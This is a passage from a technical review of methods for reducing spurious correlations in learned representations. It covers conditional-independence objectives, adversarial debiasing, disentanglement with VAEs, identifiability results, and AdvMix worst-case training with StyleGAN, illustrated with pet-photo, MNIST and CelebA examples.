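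Zhao and colleagues tested for this effect by training a gradient reversal network to transfer between three collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit appears. Accuracy on the new collection rose quickly, in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept rising. The bound would lead us to expect this decline, but the decline could also have another cause, which they illustrate with an example. One collection is spread evenly between −1 and 0 and the other between 1 and 2. An encoder that shifts both onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes them indistinguishable, but it places the positive examples of one on top of the negative examples of the other. Any classifier's error rates on the two collections then add up to 1, even though the label frequencies are equal and the lower bound is 0.

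Funke and Vicol's Proposition 3.1 concerns two subspaces, z₁ for attribute s₁ and z₂ for attribute s₂. If I(s₁; s₂) > 0 and training enforces I(z₁; z₂) = 0, then I(z_k; s_k) < H(s_k) for at least one k, so at least one subspace lacks some of the information about its own attribute. As in the pet photograph example, this is because two subspaces that identify correlated attributes perfectly also share information.

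### Independence among examples with the same value

Funke and Vicol replace full independence with two conditions:

I(z₁; z₂ | s₁) = 0 and I(z₁; z₂ | s₂) = 0.

In the pet photographs, the animal and background subspaces must be independent among the dogs, among the cats, among the outdoor pictures and among the indoor pictures. A perfect split meets these conditions. With a perfect split, for example, all dogs have the same value in the animal subspace, so among dogs that subspace provides no information about the background.

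The conditions fail if the animal subspace also records the background. Of the photographed dogs, 90% are outdoors, so among dogs the two subspaces would share the 0.47 bits needed to tell the outdoor ones from the indoor ones. The conditions allow the overlap that comes from the correlation between the attributes and penalise any further overlap. An encoder that gave every image the same representation would also meet the conditions, but it would fail at classification, so the method keeps a supervised loss for each attribute.

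Funke and Vicol assume that the attributes correlate because they share a common cause. In the pet photographs, the correlation comes from selection instead, but the conditions still apply because the animal subspace of a perfect split depends only on the animal.

### A linear example with an exact solution

Funke and Vicol first compare the objectives on a problem they can solve exactly. Two attributes, s₁ and s₂, follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 in training. The model receives two measurements, x₁ = s₁ + noise and x₂ = s₂ + noise, and estimates each attribute with a linear rule. The stated noise variance is 0.01, but the published results follow only from 0.1, so the figures below use 0.1.

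| Objective | Estimate of s₁ | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂ | 91.9% | 87.6% | 83.3% |
| Supervision and independent subspaces | 1.07x₁ − 0.46x₂ | 69.8% | 65.0% | 60.1% |
| Supervision and conditional independence | 0.91x₁ | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

Funke and Vicol report the figures for correlations of 0.8 and 0. Those for −0.8 follow from the same model.

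Full supervision on both attributes does not by itself separate them. The learned rule uses both measurements, because x₂ helps correct the noise in x₁ as long as the attributes correlate. If x₁ is 1, the rule estimates s₁ as 0.95 when x₂ is also 1, but as 0.67 when x₂ is −1. This correction improves the estimates in training but worsens them once the correlation disappears.

The rule with independent subspaces has to cancel the correlation, so it subtracts part of x₂ from its estimate of x₁. When x₁ = 1, the estimate is 0.61 if x₂ = 1 and 1.53 if x₂ = −1. The estimates of the two attributes are uncorrelated even though the attributes are correlated. This rule does worse than supervision alone, even on data like the training data.

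Under conditional independence, each estimate depends only on its own measurement. The best such rule divides x₁ by 1.1, which shrinks the estimate to allow for noise. (The paper prints the rule without this division, but that version would explain 90.0% of the variance, not the reported 90.9%.) The error does not involve the other attribute, so it stays the same at any correlation. No linear rule does better on uncorrelated data, and on data like the training data the best linear rule explains one percentage point more of the variance.

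Funke and Vicol also varied the correlation and the noise. Under a correlation shift, the performance of the rule learned from supervision alone dropped most when the training correlation was strong and the noise was intermediate. With little noise, each measurement is accurate on its own, so the other adds little.

### Shuffling subspaces within a group

Images do not allow an exact solution, so Funke and Vicol use an adversary, the *discriminator*. For the pet photographs, the training would go as follows:

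1. Encode a batch of labelled images and split each latent vector into an animal subspace and a background subspace. A linear classifier on each subspace predicts its attribute.
2. Pick one value of one attribute, such as "dog", and select the images in the batch that have it.
3. Leave the animal subspace of each dog in place and shuffle the background subspaces among the dogs.
4. Train the discriminator to tell the shuffled vectors from the unshuffled ones. It also receives the attribute value.
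5. Repeat this for cats, and then for outdoor and indoor images with the animal subspaces shuffled instead.
6. Train the encoder to reduce the classification losses and to defeat the discriminator.

If D is the probability that the discriminator gives to "unshuffled", the encoder minimises

Σₖ [L_k + log D(z, s_k) + log(1 − D(z̃, s_k))],

where L_k is the classification loss for attribute k, z is an unshuffled vector and z̃ is a shuffled one. Unshuffled vectors show how the subspaces occur together within the group, and shuffled vectors show how they would occur together if they were independent. If the discriminator cannot distinguish them, and is good enough to detect any difference, the subspaces are conditionally independent.

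Suppose the animal subspace also encodes the background. Shuffling among the dogs then creates vectors with "dog, outdoors" in one subspace and "indoors" in the other. No unshuffled vector has this contradiction, so the discriminator detects the shuffled ones easily and the encoder has to change.

Shuffling the whole batch without regard to the labels would enforce full independence. About half of the shuffled vectors would pair an animal with its less common background, compared with a tenth of the unshuffled ones. The discriminator could use this difference to tell the two groups apart even if the encoder separated the attributes perfectly, and the encoder could prevent this only by damaging one of the subspaces.

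Shuffling within groups takes more computation, in proportion to the number of attributes and the number of values per attribute. It also needs enough examples of the rare combinations. In a batch of 100 pet photographs, only about five would be indoor dogs and about five would be outdoor cats.

### Tests on digits and faces

Funke and Vicol report robust results for synthetic classification tasks with two, four and ten attributes, but these results provide no evidence about the training procedure because the encoder was not trained. They already knew the best encoder for conditional independence in these tasks, so they used it without training it and checked only that the discriminator could not beat chance.

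The encoder was trained on images of two handwritten digits side by side, each a 3 or an 8, and the model had to identify both. In the training data the two digits usually matched. Grey patches covered parts of the digits because a partly hidden 8 can look like a 3, which makes the model more likely to guess from the neighbouring digit. Without the patches, supervision alone already performed well. The encoder was a small fully connected network whose output was split into two five-dimensional subspaces.

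On test images with correlations between −1 and 1, models trained with supervision alone or with full independence lost accuracy as the correlation moved away from its training value. Models trained with conditional independence kept more stable accuracy at all the noise levels tested. All the digits came from MNIST, so the test covers a known correlation shift within one source.

Their most realistic test used CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs labelled for attributes such as hair colour and smiling. They subsampled the images so that the labels "Male" and "Smiling" had correlations of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. When the correlation was positive, men in the training set tended to smile and women tended not to. Conditional independence helped most at medium and high correlations and did no harm at low ones. The table shows the percentage of wrong predictions after training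 at 0.8, on validation images with the same correlation.

| Objective | Non-smiling women (common) | Smiling men (common) | Smiling women (rare) | Non-smiling men (rare) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision alone | 4 | 5 | 33 | 49 |
| Supervision and independent subspaces | 24 | 28 | 11 | 26 |
| Supervision and conditional independence | 9 | 9 | 19 | 25 |

Conditional independence reduced errors on non-smiling men from 49% to 25%. Full independence reduced them nearly as much, but it raised errors on the common groups to between 24% and 28%, whereas conditional independence raised them to only 9%. With conditional independence, errors were still clearly higher on rare groups than on common ones, so either the separation was incomplete or the rare groups had too few examples to learn from.

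Whether the debiased model has a lower overall error depends on the mix of faces it is tested on. Suppose the two common groups are the same size, and so are the two rare ones. If 90% of the images are bias-aligned, the rates in the table imply an overall error of about 8% for supervision alone and 10% for conditional independence. The errors would be about 23% and 16% on a balanced set, and 37% and 21% if only 10% of the images were bias-aligned. Conditional independence has the lower error once fewer than about 81% of the images are bias-aligned. At 10%, full independence would do slightly better still, with an error of 19%, but its error on data like the training data would be 25%.

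The results were similar on CelebA images with their natural correlations, where errors on non-smiling men fell from 51% to 29%. Funke and Vicol did not test on faces from any other collection. They also compared only the three objectives in the table and left out rebalancing, which would need the same labels. Their comparison is stronger because they chose the learning rates by accuracy on validation data with the same correlation as the training data, rather than on the shifted test sets.

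The method can work with fewer labels because shuffling images of men requires only the "Male" label. Funke and Vicol reduced the labels for each attribute from 10,260 to as few as 513, which left some images with one label and others with none. Conditional independence still outperformed the other objectives under correlation shift.

### An adversary that knows the target label

Giving an ordinary adversary the target label also adds conditioning. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) did this before Funke and Vicol's work, in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. Their adversary is trained to predict the bias attribute from the classifier's output probabilities and the true label.

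In the pet photographs, an adversary given the label "dog" can predict "outdoors" and be right 90% of the time. Its best possible loss without the classifier's output is 0.47 bits, and training needs only to prevent the output from improving on this. Without the label, the adversary's loss would have to reach 1 bit, which is impossible with an accurate classifier because its output reveals the label. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the strongest possible adversary cannot achieve a loss below H(bias attribute | label), then the output and the bias attribute are independent among examples with the same label. This is equalised odds, the criterion that Reddy and colleagues used.

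Their update also differs from gradient reversal. If g is the gradient of the task loss and h the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the classifier's weights, the classifier moves against

g − proj_h(g) − αh,

where proj_h(g) is the part of g that lies along h. Subtracting it keeps the classifier from helping the adversary while improving at its own task. In the earlier example of the dog outdoors, gradient reversal with a weight of 1 gave (−0.12, 0.12). With the projection and α = 1 the result is (−0.12, 0.24), which pushes harder against the background number.

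Zhang and colleagues tested the method on census records, predicting whether a person earned over $50,000 with sex as the bias attribute.

| Error rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negatives | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

Training with the adversary left no statistically significant differences between women and men, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. Much of the equality came from additional errors, as the model wrongly predicted a high income for more women with lower incomes and missed more men with high incomes. The experiment measures equal treatment on ordinary test records and does not include a correlation shift.

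Training was also difficult, and at first the models often ended closer to full independence than to equalised odds. Increasing α during training while reducing the step size helped, but Zhang and colleagues still describe the method as hard to get right. Their convergence argument relies on assumptions about the shape of the loss, and they acknowledge that neural networks usually do not satisfy them.

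Because this adversary receives only the output, the representation may still contain the bias attribute. Seo, Lee and Han (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, apply the condition to the representation F instead. They measure bias as I(F; Z | Y), where Z is the bias attribute and Y the target label, estimate it with an adversarially trained network, and add it to the training loss. They condition on Y to isolate any direct causal effect of Z on F through the image. F and Z are also associated because Z correlates with Y, which F is supposed to encode, and holding Y fixed blocks this second path.

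On CelebA, with hair colour as the target label and gender as the bias attribute, the penalty reduced I(F; Z | Y) from 0.435 to 0.111. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 53.2% to 67.4%, while average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 94.5%. Less information about gender did not always mean higher worst-group accuracy. Group DRO, a method that trains on the group with the highest loss, reached 77.6% on the worst group with I(F; Z | Y) at 0.409. Adding the penalty to Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 85.4%, the highest in this comparison. When smiling was the target label, the standard model already had a worst-group accuracy of 88.6%, and the penalty raised it by only 0.4 points.

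### Comparing features from different examples

Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) also extract separate target and bias features in *Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization*, but they do not condition on the target label. They criticize earlier adversaries for processing one example at a time. For a red 0, such an adversary tests whether the label "red" can be predicted from the target features, and may miss a correlation between those features and the pink or dark red of other digits.

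Their method, cross-sample adversarial debiasing (CSAD), therefore pairs the target features of one image with the bias features of another. In each round of training:

1. The shared encoder and the target branch learn to predict the target label.
2. A bias branch learns to predict the bias attribute from the encoder's output, without changing the encoder.
3. An estimator learns to give high scores to pairs of images with a similar bias attribute and low scores to other pairs.
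4. The encoder changes so that the estimator can no longer tell these pairs apart.

The estimator compares both the features and which other examples in the batch lie close to them. At test time only the encoder and the target branch remain.

In coloured MNIST, each digit class had its own typical colour in training. At the strongest bias tested, where colour varied least within each class, standard training reached 47.6% accuracy, an earlier gradient reversal method 81.8%, and CSAD 94.3%. CSAD's framework with a standard mutual information estimator scored 89.6%, so the separate features and the new estimator both seem to contribute. On CelebA hair colour, accuracy on bias-conflicting faces was 52.5% with standard training, 81.2% with Group DRO, and 87.5% with CSAD. These CelebA figures are not comparable with those of Seo and colleagues, who report different measures on a different part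 of the dataset.

Another test came close to the limit derived above. Zhu and colleagues trained a gender classifier on photographs from the film database IMDB in which all the women were under 30 and all the men at least 40, then tested it on photographs with the opposite combination. Accuracy was 59.9% with standard training and 70.4% with CSAD. Age determines gender in the training data, so removing all information about age would also remove gender, as with source and disease in the COVID-19 collection. The gain must therefore come from incomplete removal, perhaps because training removes the most obvious signs of age first. Both sets of photographs come from the same database, so the test involves a severe correlation shift but not a new source.

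Conditioning on the label would not have solved this problem. When the bias ratio is 100%, the label already determines the bias attribute, so Zhang and colleagues' adversary would learn nothing more from the classifier's output. It would not penalize even a classifier that relied entirely on age. At 95% agreement, the label leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the bias attribute for the adversary to reduce, all of it due to the bias-conflicting examples.

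### What has to be known in advance

Using Funke and Vicol's method requires knowing which attributes matter and having labels for them on at least some of the images. The attributes must also be discrete, because the shuffling uses groups of examples with exactly the same value. A continuous attribute such as age would first have to be divided into ranges, and differences within each range could remain correlated with the other attribute.

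Someone must also decide which correlations the model should ignore. Funke and Vicol consider this reasonable in fairness applications, where race or gender should not affect a decision. In other settings, someone must judge whether the correlation will last. In the linear example, ignoring a stable correlation of 0.8 reduces the variance explained from 91.9% to 90.9%. Funke and Vicol suggest combining their method with others that compare several training environments to find which correlations change.

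The labels may also be too coarse. Suppose the dogs in the photographs are huskies, mostly outdoors, and poodles, mostly indoors, but the labels record only "dog". Breed and background are then correlated among the dogs. If the encoder has to make the subspaces independent within this group, it must lose information about the background or about the breed, which may help it recognise dogs. *Coordinated Disentanglement with Iterative Mode Discovery Under Hidden Correlations* (2026) proves a result of this kind and conditions on such hidden subgroups, called modes, instead of on the labelled attribute alone. *CAD-VAE* (2025) instead adds a third subspace for the information that the target label and the bias attribute share, and makes the predictions of the two attributes independent given that subspace.

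Even perfect conditional independence holds only across groups of images, so changing the bias attribute of a single image can still change its prediction. Suppose a classifier recognises half of the dogs only outdoors and the other half only indoors. If both kinds of dog are equally common in each setting, its accuracy on dogs is 50% in both, and its output is independent of the background among dogs. Yet moving any one dog to the other setting would change the prediction. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) shows that independence conditions of this type are necessary but not sufficient for predictions to stay the same when only the bias attribute changes. Observational data cannot guarantee this stronger property, although enforcing the conditions worked well in the paper's experiments.

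## Learning separate factors without labels

Funke and Vicol's method, like earlier adversarial methods, needs labels for the bias attribute. If a network could separate the factors of an image without labels, the background would end up in its own part of the representation, where a person could find and discard it. Researchers have mostly pursued this idea with *variational autoencoders* (VAEs) and mostly tested it on images whose factors vary independently, whereas the factors in biased data are correlated.

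### How a VAE separates factors

A VAE trains an encoder and a decoder together on unlabelled images. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ for every latent coordinate j. The procedure draws a random value for each coordinate from the corresponding normal distribution, and the decoder reconstructs the image from these values. Training minimises

(reconstruction error) + β × Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²).

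The sum measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed *prior*, in which the coordinates are independent and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The ordinary VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE uses a larger value.

The penalty discourages the encoder from passing information to the decoder. A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing to the penalty, but it also gives the decoder no information about the image. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 2.3 at β = 1 and 9.2 at β = 4, so using the coordinate lowers the total loss only if the reconstruction term improves by more than that. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes this as reducing the capacity of an information bottleneck. According to *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2016), good separation generally needs β above 1 but suffers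 if β is too high, and reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how well the factors are separated.

Limited capacity does not explain why each coordinate should hold one factor instead of a mixture. The usual explanation is the prior, which pushes the coordinates towards independence. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, point out that normalizing flows, another family of generative networks, train under the same pressure but usually fail to separate factors. They attribute the VAE's advantage to the separate noise on each coordinate, which leads the decoder to change the image in orthogonal directions for different coordinates.

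### Why the images alone cannot settle it

Suppose a set of images has two independent factors, the size of the animal *a* and the brightness of the background *b*, and both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

This rotates and reflects the two axes. Both *u* and *v* have variance 1 and their covariance is 0, so they are also independent standard normal variables. A decoder can recover *a* and *b* from them and produce the same images with the same frequencies. But an image with a = 1 and b = 1 has u = 1.41 and v = 0, and darkening only the background to b = −1 changes both coordinates, giving u = 0 and v = 1.41. Each new coordinate mixes size and brightness, and the images give no reason to prefer the original pair.

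In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove this in general. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every factor. The factors need not be normal, since one can convert uniform factors to normal ones, rotate them and convert them back. A model may still separate the factors in practice, but only if its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

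Locatello and colleagues tested existing assumptions by training more than 12,000 models. They ran six VAE methods on seven image datasets, with six penalty strengths and 50 random starts each, and scored the results against the true factors. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start.

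A user without labels would therefore need some way to recognise a good run, but reconstruction error and other label-free measures did not do this reliably. Settings that had previously scored best matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the dataset and metric stayed the same. This fell to 59.3% on a different dataset and to 54.9% when the metric changed too. Better-separated representations also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for later tasks, although Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models separated the factors well.

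### When the factors are correlated

Spurious correlation adds another problem, because a model with independent coordinates fits correlated data best when it mixes the factors. A model of the pet photographs with one coordinate for the animal and an independent one for the background would generate all four kinds of photograph equally often, although 90% of the training photographs are bias-aligned. Encoding a photograph's kind would take 2 bits on average under this model, but only 1.47 bits under the true frequencies. The difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information between animal and background.

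Another model could use one coordinate for the animal and one for whether the background is the usual one for that animal. These two are independent in the training photographs, so this model fits them perfectly. But replacing a dog with a cat in the same field changes both coordinates. For continuous factors, Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* that if the factors are correlated and the prior is independent, a model can match the data distribution only with an entangled representation. Funke and Vicol found a similar conflict between independence and accuracy with labelled attributes.

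Träuble and colleagues tested the same six VAE methods on artificially correlated versions of three standard datasets: dSprites (flat shapes), Shapes3D (an object in a coloured room) and MPI3D (a robot arm). In each of five versions they correlated one pair of factors by sampling images with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / 2σ²),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two factors scaled to run from 0 to 1. A smaller σ means a stronger correlation. At σ = 0.2, a combination of opposite extremes is about four millionths as likely as a matching pair, and at σ = 0.7 about 36% as likely.

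The table gives their entanglement score, which is higher when two factors are harder to separate in the representation.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: orientation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
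| MPI3D: two movements of the arm | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

These are averages over 180 models per setting, so they don't show what share of models failed. On Shapes3D at σ = 0.2 and 0.4, Träuble and colleagues typically found two coordinates that each encoded both size and angle. One followed the main line of the correlation, and the other followed the smaller deviations from it, much like the "usual background" coordinate above. Even the run with the best overall disentanglement score at σ = 0.2 had such a pair. The effect was much weaker on the other two datasets.

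A few labels undid much of the mixing. Träuble and colleagues took a trained model, found the two coordinates that mixed the factors, fitted a linear regression to predict the true factors from them, and replaced the coordinates with the predictions. With 100 labelled images, the Shapes3D score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 at σ = 0.2, and from 0.26 to 0.10 at σ = 0.4. With 10,000 labels, the first score fell only to 0.15 and the second stayed at 0.10. The linear version can fail if the mixture extends over more than two coordinates, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order.

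*Weak supervision* worked better still. It trains on pairs of images that differ in one factor, without a label for which factor it is. The method estimates which coordinates the two images share and averages them, so that only the remaining coordinates can account for the difference. Across 360 models, separation was consistently much better and often perfect, however strong the correlation. The pairs also followed the correlation, so size usually changed only slightly while the angle stayed the same. For the pet photographs, such a pair might show the same dog in the same pose on the sofa and in a field, but no such pair would exist at a bias ratio of 100%.

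### Combinations missing from the training data

Much of the interest in separate factors comes from the hope that a model can recombine them. A model that has learned "cat" and "outdoors" separately should cope with an outdoor cat even if none appeared in training. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, tested this by removing combinations from dSprites and Shapes3D and having VAEs reconstruct the missing images. On dSprites they removed, in separate experiments:

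- one narrow combination of all five factors, namely ellipses of a certain size and rotation in one corner;
- all squares in the right half of the image, while other shapes still appeared there and squares still appeared on the left;
- everything in the right half.

The models reconstructed the missing ellipses but failed on the squares and on the empty half, regardless of how well they had separated the factors. For a missing square, the more disentangled models tended to draw the most similar shape they had been trained on at that position, while the entangled ones drew a blob in the right place. A decoder given the true factor values, a perfectly disentangled representation, also failed. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports a similar error in its baseline models, which often got an object's colour right but drew the shape that had accompanied that colour in training.

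Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined how highly disentangled models represent unseen combinations of factors. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the encoder placed these combinations in regions of the latent space that belonged to familiar ones. On MPI3D the shift was smaller, but the positions became more variable. Errors in the decoder alone would matter little for debiasing, because a classifier uses only the encoder. But since the encoder also misplaced the images, a classifier that used these representations could make the same mistakes as the decoder.

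Träuble and colleagues had a more favourable result with an entangled model. It reconstructed large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with practically zero probability in training, and its encoder placed these images where extending the training pattern would put them. However, they examined mainly one model in detail. The choice of factors may also explain the difference, since size and angle change gradually, whereas the failures above involved replacing one shape with another. *Lost in Latent Space* likewise concludes that success depends on how the factors combine to produce the image.

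Later work remains divided on whether disentanglement helps models handle new combinations of factors. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (Montero, Bowers and Malhotra, 2024) still describes disentangled models' ability to do so as extremely limited. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) found that vision transformers that separated shape and colour better were also more accurate on unseen combinations of the two. However, those transformers differed in pretraining, which could explain both the separation and the accuracy. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) still calls the relationship unclear and identifies interacting factors as the hard case.

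### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

A set of factors is *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one solution, apart from the order and scale of the coordinates. Simon and colleagues prove that correlated factors can be identified without labels. Apart from technical conditions, they assume that each factor changes the image in a direction orthogonal to the others, and that every combination of factor values can occur. In their example, altitude and temperature are correlated, but a heated room on a mountain is possible. By analogy, the pet photographs meet the second assumption at a bias ratio of 90% but not at 100%. For independent factors of unlimited range, the proof allows at most one to be normally distributed, which excludes the rotation example above.

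The main experiment trained 720 normalizing flows on synthetic data that met the assumptions. Flows trained with a penalty for non-orthogonal directions often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether the factors were correlated or independent. Flows trained without the penalty fitted the data equally well but did not recover the factors.

One of their two measures, the mean correlation between true and recovered factors, can be misleading here. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that it approaches 1 for entangled encoders when the factors are highly correlated. For example, an encoder that outputs z₁ + ½z₂ and z₂ + ½z₁ scores 0.89 if z₁ and z₂ are uncorrelated, but 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. Simon and colleagues' other measure, which is zero only for exact recovery, also improved.

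*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) relies instead on preset rules for how parts of two representations may combine into a valid image. The method does not penalise correlation between coordinates, and on Shapes3D its disentanglement score fell only from 0.84 to about 0.80 when up to three pairs of factors were correlated.

Other results use several *environments*, meaning datasets in which the factors have different distributions but produce the observations in the same way. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) does not assume knowledge of which factors changed between environments, but it requires many sufficiently different environments. If one factor influences a second, its conditions call for eight environments for these two factors alone. The recovered version of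 the second factor may also still be mixed with the first, so if the first is the bias attribute, the result does not guarantee the separation that debiasing needs.

Stronger assumptions can reduce the number of environments needed. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) needs only two sufficiently different auxiliary environments, provided that the observed variables are an invertible function of the underlying sources. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (2026) assumes that the observations are linear mixtures and that each environment rescales the factors differently. In the worst case, its proof uses five environments for two factors and 715 for ten, although far fewer often suffice. Even with enough environments, a factor's sign can flip between them, so a high value might mean a bright background in one and a dark background in another.

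*Unveiling Invariant and Transferable Latent Factors Across Heterogeneous Environments via ATLAS* (2026) aims more modestly to separate a block of factors that stay the same across environments from a block that varies. It assumes that the two blocks are uncorrelated within every environment, and notes that observational data alone cannot disprove this. The assumption would fail for the animal and the background if every collection of pet photographs showed dogs mostly outdoors and only the strength of that link varied.

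## Training on worst-case edits from an image generator

Most of the methods so far use a disentangled representation as input to a classifier. With a decoder, the representation can also be used to generate new training images. For example, one could replace the field in a photograph of a dog with a sofa and keep the label "dog". Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind presented a method of this kind, AdvMix (adversarial mixing with disentangled representations), at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2020. AdvMix is a form of worst-case training because it picks the edit that the current classifier handles worst.

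### Relevant and irrelevant latents

AdvMix assumes a decoder that produces each image from two groups of latent numbers, x = dec(z∥, z⊥). The first group is relevant to the label and the second is not, in the sense that

P(y | z∥, z⊥) = P(y | z∥).

For a coloured digit, z∥ would hold the shape and z⊥ the colour. The condition allows colour and label to correlate in the data. It only requires that colour adds nothing for someone who already knows the shape. Training then aims to

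minimise over f the average of max over z̃⊥ of L(f(dec(z∥, z̃⊥)), y).

Each image keeps its own shape and label, and the search replaces its colour.

Suppose the current classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.9 when the digit is red, 0.5 when it is blue and 0.2 when it is green. The losses are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so AdvMix trains on the green version. *Random mixing* (RandMix), the natural baseline, draws the colour at random from the generator. If all three colours are equally likely, its average loss is 0.80. If 99.9% of the draws are red, the average is 0.11, almost the same as for red digits alone, and training does little to correct the errors on green and blue.

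A more common way to create training images is *mixup*, which averages two images pixel by pixel and averages their labels. Gowal and colleagues compare it with AdvMix on 200 points in a plane, where one coordinate depends on the label and the other on an irrelevant factor. AdvMix added points within the existing clusters, while mixup also added points in the empty space between them. The researchers acknowledge that AdvMix, unlike mixup, had access to the true factors in this example.

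### From a photograph to StyleGAN's latents

Nobody has a decoder with a perfect split, so AdvMix uses StyleGAN, which generates an image in stages from low to high resolution. A latent vector controls the *style* at each stage, and the styles for different stages can come from different images. In faces, the coarse styles affect features such as pose, and the fine styles mainly affect the colour scheme. Gowal and colleagues use the coarse styles as z∥ and the fine styles as z⊥.

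StyleGAN turns latents into images but has no encoder for the opposite direction. AdvMix therefore searches for the latents of each training image:

1. Start from the average latents and generate an image.
2. Compare it with the photograph, both pixel by pixel and through the internal activations of VGG-16, an image recognition network.
3. Replace the fine styles with random ones, generate a second image and compare its activations with those of the photograph too, at a fifth of the weight.
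4. Adjust the latents to reduce the differences, and repeat. The published code takes 2,000 steps.

Several sets of latents can produce the same image, but some give poor results when mixed with other styles, so the third step favours latents that mix well. The search runs once per dataset, before classifier training begins.

During training, a second search looks for a variant of each image that the classifier gets wrong:

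1. Combine the image's coarse styles with fine styles drawn at random from the generator.
2. Compute how the classifier's loss responds to each fine-style number, and move the numbers in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a number has moved more than 0.03 from its starting value, return it to that limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps seven times, and the whole search from five random starts.
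5. Train the classifier on the variant with the highest loss, using the original label.

This procedure is *projected gradient ascent*, where "projected" refers to the third step. The limit keeps the styles close to those the generator normally produces. Because the limit is small, the random starts probably determine most of the variant's appearance, and the gradient steps refine it.

### Coloured digits

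In the first experiment, Gowal and colleagues coloured the MNIST training digits by class, much as Zhu and colleagues did. A parameter σ set how far individual digits could deviate from their class's mean colour. The test digits had random colours unrelated to their class. AdvMix and RandMix were more accurate than the other methods at every σ. Worst-case training on pixels did better than standard training and mixup, because small pixel changes include slight changes of colour.

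At σ = 0, every digit of a class has exactly the same colour, so the bias ratio is 100%. Such data cannot show that shape matters and colour does not, so AdvMix builds in that assumption by dividing styles into coarse and fine. The generator also has to draw combinations that are absent from its training data, such as a 3 in the colour of the 7s. The autoencoders that Montero and colleagues tested failed at a similar task, drawing a familiar shape at a new position. Colour may be easier because StyleGAN can apply it in the last stage, after it has drawn the shape.

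AdvMix and RandMix should both do well if the generator produces all colours equally often. To reveal a difference between them, Gowal and colleagues biased the generator's training data. In one set of tests, the data contained mostly zeros, or mostly zeros and ones, and therefore mostly the colours of those digits. In another, all digits were pure red, green or blue, and the classifier was a linear model.

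| Generator's training data | Classifier | RandMix accuracy | AdvMix accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Convolutional | 99.11% | 99.19% |
| Mostly zeros and ones | Convolutional | 98.87% | 99.07% |
| Mostly zeros | Convolutional | 97.63% | 98.79% |
| Red, green and blue, unbiased | Linear | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% red | Linear | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% red | Linear | 53.56% | 85.00% |

The differences in the first three rows are small because each mean colour contains some red, green and blue, so a network trained on a few colours also learns something about the others. Pure colours don't overlap in this way, so a linear classifier, which has separate weights for the red, green and blue values of each pixel, can learn the green weights only from green digits. RandMix rarely produced green digits when its generator was trained on 99.9% red digits.

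Gowal and colleagues attribute AdvMix's stable accuracy to its systematic search for the colours that the classifier gets wrong. The five random starts alone would help. If one draw in 1,000 is green or blue, about one image in 200 gets at least one, and AdvMix selects it whenever it has the highest loss. The gradient steps may find further cases, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of the random starts.

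With the unbiased generator, RandMix did 3.5 percentage points better than AdvMix. Gowal and colleagues suggest that this is because adversarial training can be unstable. The gap could also come from the objectives. RandMix trains here on the same mixture of colours as the test set, so it directly minimises the error that the test measures. AdvMix concentrates on the hardest colour for each digit, and a linear classifier may have to lose some accuracy on the other colours to improve on that one. The convolutional network, which is more flexible, showed no such loss.

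### Faces

The second experiment used CelebA without changing its correlations. A small five-layer network learned four attributes separately. The fine styles were those for resolutions from 128 × 128 to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Gowal and colleagues numbered the attributes from easiest to hardest and named only smiling in the results, withholding the other three names because of their sensitive connotations.

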